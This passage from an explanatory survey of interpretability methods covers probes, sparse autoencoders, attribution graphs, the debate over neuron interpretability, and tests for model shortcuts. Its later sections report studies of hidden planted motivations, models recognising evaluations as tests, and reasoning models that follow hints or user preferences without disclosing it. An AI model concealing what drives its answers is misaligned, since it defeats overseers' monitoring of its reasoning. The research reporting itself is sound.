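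The paper also correlated many separate summaries of the random activations with sentiment and found "significant" results. A test with a 5% threshold gives about five false positives in 100 tries, and a correction for multiple comparisons removes most of them. The correction doesn't help with the probe, whose accuracy can be well above chance even on a random network. Checking the probe requires running it on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. If it scored 85% on the trained network and 75% on the random one, only the ten-point difference could come from training. A randomised copy takes almost no effort to make, unlike an untrained copy of a brain, which neuroscientists can't build. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends further controls, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

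### Whether the network uses a feature

Even a feature that training did put there may play no part in the output. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small network that computes two activations,

h₁ = 0.7 × income + 0.3 × savings and h₂ = phone top-ups,

and then outputs h₁ + 0 × h₂. A probe would recover top-ups perfectly from h₂, but the score ignores them. The information is present and the model doesn't use it. To tell these apart one has to intervene on the activations.

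Ablation sets an activation, or the part of it along one direction, to zero or to its average. Applicant A, with an income of 40 and savings of 60, has h₁ = 46. Zeroing h₂ leaves A's score at 46, while zeroing h₁ reduces it to 0. A score of 0 is far outside the network's normal range, so investigators can learn little from it about how much h₁ matters in practice. Many therefore substitute the average.

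Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The investigator picks two inputs with different outputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and calculates

share recovered = (patched output − second output) ÷ (first output − second output).

A second applicant has an income of 60, savings of 60 and top-ups of 90, and scores 60. Copying this applicant's h₁ into A's run raises A's score from 46 to 60, a 100% share of the difference between their scores. Copying h₂ has no effect. With a language model, the two inputs might be questions about the capitals of France and Italy, and the investigator would look for the layer and word at which copying an activation changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The model really produces the activations used in both runs, but it may never produce them in the combination that copying creates.

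In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations, a + αd, and observe the resulting behaviour. If adding a "French" direction makes a model reply in French, the direction can control the language of the reply. But a large α can push activations outside their usual range, so steering is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering. Superposition also causes side effects. In the example with three directions, adding d₁ to activations that contain only feature 2 cuts the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.5.

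A negative result from ablation is hard to interpret because networks often contain backups. If the lender's network also computed h₃, an exact copy of h₁, and returned the larger of the two, ablating either alone would leave every score unchanged. A careless investigator would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a deeper problem than false positives. When several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal test, and which one the investigator reports depends on small choices in the experiment. Patching has a related weakness, since a patch along a chosen direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

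The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that must yield answers to a stated set of questions about interventions, with a stated error. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't make the questions easier to choose. In the lender's case, ablating pairs of activations as well as single ones would reveal the backup, but a network with thousands of activations has millions of pairs.

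### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require the investigator to name the feature first. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to find the directions without labels. Its encoder turns the activations a into a long list z of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc),

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise the average of

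‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each input from only a few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one candidate feature. There are usually many more candidate features than activations in the layer. For a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 activations, a common choice is 32 times as many candidate features, or 73,728.

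In the example with three directions, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the true directions and the offsets are zero. If feature 1 is present alone, the encoder calculates 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is λ. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the ReLU leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, and the loss is 0.25 + λ.

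The candidate features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model then predicts from the description whether the feature will be active on new passages.

This describes when a feature is active, which need not match what it does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines the weights instead. The encoder weights determine what switches a feature on, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the activations, so one can calculate which output tokens it promotes without running the model on any text. By the paper's criterion, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent cluster of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share is near zero in the early layers, where features mostly recognise input tokens,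 and over 50% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng checked these predictions by ablation. They set a feature's strength to zero and measured the change in its main token's logit, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They compared each feature with a control of matched size that was active at the same place but had no coherent tokens. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that the selected features affect the output. However, they tested only features that they had already predicted from the weights to have a clear effect on tokens, and they tested each one only on the passage where it was most active.

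A broader test gave a more mixed result. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose features tied to a single word because removing such a feature has a clear expected effect, which is that the model should be less inclined to produce that word. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. Ablating the features lowered the word's logit by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the layers, but most individual effects were small. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns moved the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers.

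The results also depended on who trained the autoencoder. On the same language model, features from the GemmaScope and BatchTopK families of autoencoders were hard to replace. With the LlamaScope family, the ablated word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, so other features evidently carried the same information. Cho and colleagues could not explain the difference by the activation function and suspect the training recipe. A claim that "the model needs this feature" is therefore partly a claim about the autoencoder, even for simple features like these.

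### Whether autoencoders find the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have judged autoencoders by indirect measures. The commonest is explained variance,

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) ÷ (variance of the activations),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. In February 2026 Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial data for which they did know the answer. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four leading types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means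 the same direction.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, perhaps because it fixes exactly how many features may be active on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

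Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The training objective encourages this, because leaving out a feature that appears three times in a million examples adds almost nothing to the average error. These autoencoders are therefore weakest when used to audit a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to compare ordinary autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. One had a frozen random decoder, and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual measures detected real features, the fully trained autoencoders should have scored much better than the restricted ones.

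| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which gives it a component perpendicular to the original of up to 0.6 times its length. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn, and the encoder can learn too. The comparison therefore makes high scores on these measures poor evidence that trained autoencoders have found the model's own features, though it doesn't prove that they find nothing.

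The measures used to evaluate sparse autoencoders can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite, by repeating them with different random seeds, checking them against artificial data and tracking their scores during training. Two failed badly. They are meant to measure how precisely ablating features removes a concept, but at some settings an autoencoder's scores fell the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest in each of the three training runs.

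Chanin found that, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, two single scores for the accuracy of feature descriptions had to differ by about 0.016 to be distinguishable from noise. If that threshold roughly applies to the table, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is real but small. The most reliable evaluation used 113 datasets instead of 5, so better benchmarks look achievable.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from one to another. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, try to show the steps for a single prompt. The method first trains a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, so that its features can stand in for the layer's computation. It then runs the prompt and freezes the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words. With that fixed,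 each feature affects later ones in proportion to its strength. In the simplest case,

weight of the link = strength of the earlier feature × (direction it writes · direction the later feature reads).

The investigator removes weak links and groups similar features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this path by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

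The graph describes the replacement model, not the original network, and includes "error" terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Any doubts about the features also apply to the graph. The intervention with California is therefore better evidence than the graph. The Anthropic researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

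### Natural language autoencoders

Both tools leave a specialist with a great deal to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces sentences instead of lists of features. It starts with three copies of one language model:

- The target model stays fixed and supplies the activations.
- The verbaliser takes one activation vector and writes a text explanation.
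- The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original vector.

The training signal is how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to a higher score, trains the verbaliser to write explanations from which the reconstructor can recover the original vector. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list z.

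This signal does not directly reward true explanations. In principle, the two trained copies could settle on a code that works well between them but misleads a human reader. Anthropic reports that the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, but the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues give reason not to assume that better reconstruction always brings more informative explanations.

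The most useful evidence comes from a task with a known answer. An auditor had to identify a hidden motivation that Anthropic had trained into a version of its model Claude Haiku 3.5. The motivation was behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Earlier tools had worked by leading the auditor to the training data responsible, so this time the auditor had no access to those data. It identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

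That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five-sixths of the time. The developers had also planted the model's motivation, which produced many visible symptoms. Anthropic calls the game a toy and interprets the results cautiously.

Anthropic has also used the method to look for signs that a model represents a situation as a test. In one evaluation of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such signs appeared in 16% of the explanations, although the model's own output never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for problems in a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations. This difference suggests that the explanations reflect something real in the model's activations. But there is no independent record of what the activations represent, so the percentages could be far from the true rates.

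The explanations sometimes contain false statements. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch mistakes like this by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and confirms them by other methods. The verbaliser also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation vector it explains, which takes too much computation to do for every token of a long transcript.

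### The dispute over neurons

All of these tools are based on the assumption that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption rests on a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition.

Cammarata now interprets InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that both share. When researchers first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. When the network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader concepts, such as cars in general, and don't combine unrelated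 ones.

The other part concerns language models, where "neuron" means a unit inside the blocks that process each token separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata divides each neuron's activation into a positive and a negative "pole" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

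Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that grow offshoots during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks arbitrary unless you know its history. Whether it does one job or several depends on how a job is defined. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% varies with this definition and with how many weak activations are included, and describes the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

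The essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

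Potts's objection has since become somewhat weaker. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant causal role. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

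Random text is an easy test of a description, since even "boats" separates a passage about the Titanic from most other writing. A harder test is to use the description to simulate a neuron's activations, replace the real activations with the simulated ones, and measure how much of the damage from ablating the neuron disappears. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% of what could be recovered, but only for strong activations. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

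Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached partly similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons are related to the fact.

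The number of neurons needed for each token weakens the optimistic case. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured this number in 23 open models, holding each to the 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model in Goodfire's test keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%.

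These results are compatible with Cammarata's claim about single neurons, because a neuron can have one clear job even in a prediction that involves 286,000 of them. This may also be why Cammarata's 90% is so much higher than Hilton's 0.01%. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a job one can name, while Hilton's figure seems to concern how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Named neurons would be a real advance for someone who wants to know which internal features a model uses, because they belong to the model and don't depend on how an autoencoder was trained. The answer still wouldn't be short, since a single prediction can involve so many neurons.

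Descriptions that fit neurons on ordinary text may not fit them in new situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in such situations.

### What the laboratories now want from interpretability

The two best-known industrial teams now give less priority to explaining all of a network's features. Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, after simple linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team now looks for problems that matter for safety, keeps those where experience with a model's internals gives an advantage, and prefers ones it can test on current models. One of Nanda's examples is steering a model so that it does not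 treat a situation as a test, which is useful even if no one can explain every feature involved.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction but still studies features. It developed natural language autoencoders partly because experts have to do so much to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. It used the new autoencoders in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model.

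Researchers now judge a tool by whether it does a job better than a simpler alternative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applied this standard to neurons. With no extra training, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. So a developer who has labelled examples of harmful text would probably do better to train a classifier, and neurons are most useful to one who doesn't yet know what to label.

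## Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut

Knowing which features a model uses isn't enough to judge whether it should use them. An attribution method or a probe might show that a model's output depends on asthma, but only someone who knows about patients and hospitals can say whether that dependence is a mistake.

Researchers discovered the asthma rule that Lipton described in the 1990s, when they trained several kinds of model on pneumonia patients' records. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model had learned the rule in a readable form, and doctors recognised it as a result of the extra treatment given to asthma patients. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for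 HealthCare*, using a model that adds up a separate, readable effect for each feature. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

In a second case, many groups trained networks during the COVID-19 pandemic to detect the disease from chest X-rays. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (Alex DeGrave and colleagues, 2021) reported that such networks relied partly on artefacts, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The positive and negative training images often came from different hospitals, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. It then did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

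The link between asthma and survival was real, while the marks on the X-rays had nothing to do with disease. But test accuracy revealed neither problem, just as it hadn't revealed the reliance on newsgroup headers that people found using LIME.

### Paired examples

Changing one input for one applicant was enough to tell the two lending models apart because each model always gives the same score for the same inputs. A language model's answer can vary between runs on the same input, so an investigator needs to test many pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature and check whether the decisions change more often in one direction than the other.

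Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the copy with the feature, c the number in which it approves only the copy without it, and n the number of pairs. Then

effect on the approval rate = (b − c) ÷ n,

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

If b = 40 and c = 10 in 1,000 pairs, the feature raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. The statistic is 900 ÷ 50 = 18, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If b and c were both 25, the statistic would be zero. The changes could then be random, or the feature could have helped some applicants and hurt as many others.

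*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this test for seven language models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. One language model read 30 of the inputs and suggested features that might matter, and others wrote and checked the pairs. The significance threshold became stricter as the number of suggested features grew. In hiring, several models favoured women, and several favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by three to five points.

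On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said they belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one copy and said that creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. In pairs where the decision changed, the model's written reasoning cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time.

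Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, so someone still has to judge whether the model should use the feature. Religion clearly shouldn't affect a loan decision, but Spanish ability, which raised one model's rate of interview offers by four points, could be relevant to some jobs. Changing only one feature is also hard. Replacing "Neil" with "Neila" changes the apparent gender but also replaces a common name with a rare one. The procedure includes a filter for such side effects, and gender is a more convincing explanation when changing pronouns has the same effect as changing names.

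### Accuracy by subgroup

A shortcut does the most harm in cases where it favours the wrong answer. If those cases are rare, a model can get them wrong and still have high average accuracy. Suppose the lender's past customers all had prepaid phones and their top-ups matched their incomes. Some new applicants have monthly phone contracts, so they buy no top-ups. A contract customer with an income of 70 and savings of 40 scores 35 + 12 + 0 = 47 and is refused. A prepaid customer with the same income and savings has top-ups of 70 and scores 61.

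Suppose also that the lender can find out who would have repaid, including those it refused, which real lenders usually can't. Its results might look like this:

| | Applicants | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid phone | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Phone contract | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

The model is wrong about most contract customers, even though its overall accuracy is 93.2%. With only 50 contract customers, the standard error of the accuracy for that group is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 7 points. The true figure is probably between 26% and 54%, still far below 96%. A sample of five contract customers would have been too small to tell us much.

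Low accuracy in a subgroup doesn't prove that a shortcut is responsible, because contract customers might be harder to predict. The lender can check by combining the two tests. If raising top-ups from 0 to the applicant's income turns most of the wrong refusals into approvals, the model's use of top-ups explains the errors. But the lender has to think of dividing applicants by type of phone, because a breakdown by age or region might show nothing unusual.

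### Planting a shortcut

Investigators who suspect a shortcut in a real model usually have no independent record of what the model relies on. To measure how well a method detects shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. They can create such models by planting an artefact in the training data.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays came with five bone-age categories for a network to predict. In one version of the training data, every image from the pre-puberty category carried a hospital tag with the letters "MGH". Other versions used a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The researchers then confirmed that each network had learned to use its artefact. They took images without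 it that the network had placed in other categories, added the artefact, and calculated

spurious score = (images that switch to the artefact's category) ÷ (images tested).

They counted a network as relying on the artefact if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and category. Since this is itself a paired test, it gave them a reliable answer against which to compare three kinds of explanation:

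- Feature attribution, in the form of saliency maps, or heat maps. They tried four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- Concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. They used a method called TCAV.
- Training point ranking, which lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction.

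When the researchers knew what to look for, the heat maps highlighted the tag. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, partly because it has no sharp outline that would stand out on a map.

The heat maps also gave false alarms. They often highlighted the tag when the researchers gave a tagged image to a normal network, which ignored the tag. The table gives the similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

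| | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores hardly differed between a network that used the tag and one that ignored it. With plain gradients, the network that ignored the tag even scored higher. So a heat map that highlights a suspicious mark is poor evidence that the network uses it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

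All three kinds of explanation failed when the user did not know about the artefact. Such a user will mostly inspect ordinary images, which have no tag for a heat map to highlight. TCAV only tests concepts that the user supplies, and when the researchers supplied only ordinary clinical concepts, its results for the two types of network did not differ significantly. Training point ranking can bring up tagged training images, but the user has to start from an image with the tag and recognise what those images have in common. Less visible shortcuts would be even harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which few people would think to look for.

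They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4 if people saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Training point ranking also lowered the rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, so at least some of this caution was unrelated to the shortcut. Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the network with the shortcut, giving it a median rating of 2.

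### Replacing the human reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion by testing whether explanations contain any information about a shortcut, even if people can't see it. For each artefact, they used simple computer-generated pictures of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type to tell which type had produced an explanation, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where 50% is chance.

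On one set of pictures, the classifier's accuracy was 72–83% with heat maps from Integrated Gradients and 80–89% with influential training examples. On the other set, its accuracy with heat maps was 99–100%. With concepts extracted from the network, accuracy was lower, at 57–74% across both sets. The scores were above chance even for pictures without the artefact from categories unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing suspicious in the explanation.

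Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps by visual similarity, and Cardozo and colleagues used artificial explanations to show that this can be very misleading. On the test for a known artefact, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect ones scored 1.000. A classifier easily separated the two cases, with an accuracy of 51% on the noise and 82% on the perfect maps. The earlier experiment's result for ordinary hand X-rays is also hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, the maps from networks with and without the tag shortcut had a similarity of only 0.35–0.39, but interpreting this difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

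The more important difference is that the classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks, labelled by whether each network relied on this artefact, while a hospital engineer has one network and no labels. The experiment also didn't test whether a classifier trained on one artefact could detect another, which a search for unknown shortcuts would require. The classifier could use any difference between the two groups of networks, so it may have detected some other effect of training on altered pictures. The results show that explanations can contain information that people miss, but they don't give the engineer a way to extract it.

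### Planted hints in language models

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to offer an easier way to detect shortcuts, since anyone can read what they considered. Researchers test this with planted hints. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Two rates summarise the results:

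influence rate = (answers that switch to the hinted option) ÷ (questions with a hint),

admission rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (switched answers).

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. It found an admission rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young (2026). Young's *Lie to Me* repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six types of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The average influence rate ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. The admission rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

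Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint's influence when the hint involved social pressure. They acknowledged it 36% of the time when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, 54% when it was an expert's opinion, and 79% when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. This is a problem for anyone who monitors models' reasoning, because deference to a user or an expert is a much more common influence than a stolen answer key.

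The absolute rates are uncertain. Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The average across all the models was 70% or 83%, depending on how the reasoning was classified. Each question was also run only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. The differences between types of hint are probably more reliable than any single rate.

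A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including several whose parameters are not public. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among those with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so these rates don't measure how often models disclose a hint that influenced them. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints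 in 68% of trials that contained none. The instruction also made them less accurate and more likely to follow the hints.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. The false reports weaken this conclusion, since models evidently tend to report a hint when someone suggests there is one.

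Written reasoning can still reduce a hint's influence, even if it doesn't reveal that influence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) added the remark "I think the answer is X" to questions that models had answered correctly without it. At the last stage of its training, Tulu-3 switched to X on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly and on 1% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%, perhaps because there is less to work out. A keyword search of 109 knowledge answers in which Tulu-3 or OLMo-2 reasoned first and still switched to X found two possible references to the remark, but both were false matches.

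Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer doesn't reliably reveal whether it relied on a shortcut. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text directly into models' reasoning, which changed many of the answers. When asked about the change, most models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception and disclosed plausible insertions about 71% of the time.

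### Hints that arrive through tools

Language models often get information from emails, files and web pages that they retrieve with tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source matters. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added evidence of the user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

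The main measure combines how often answers follow the preference with how often the reasoning records a decision to do so:

unrecorded influence = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those, the decision goes unrecorded in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6). This test is stricter than looking for any mention of the hint, because a passing mention of the user's politics doesn't count.

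All 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The wording was identical in both, so it can't explain the difference. The absolute rates are less certain. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence. To limit this, the rates include only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. A second judge model gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main pattern.

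Gema and colleagues also asked two other language models to detect from the transcripts whether an answer had followed the user's preference. Reading the reasoning detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the evidence was in the user's message. A lender whose model retrieves applicants' files through a tool would therefore learn more about the model's shortcuts by changing the files and comparing the decisions than by reading the model's reasoning.

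## The range of inputs on which a model is valid

A model that relies on sensible features can still go wrong on inputs unlike those it learned from. Shen's question about where a model is "well-defined" could refer to any of three conditions:

- The model returns an output for the input.
- The training data contain similar inputs, so the input has support.
- The prediction is reliable enough for the intended use.

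Most models return an output for any input. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs, for example, will label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog. The software raises no error, so support and reliability need separate tests.

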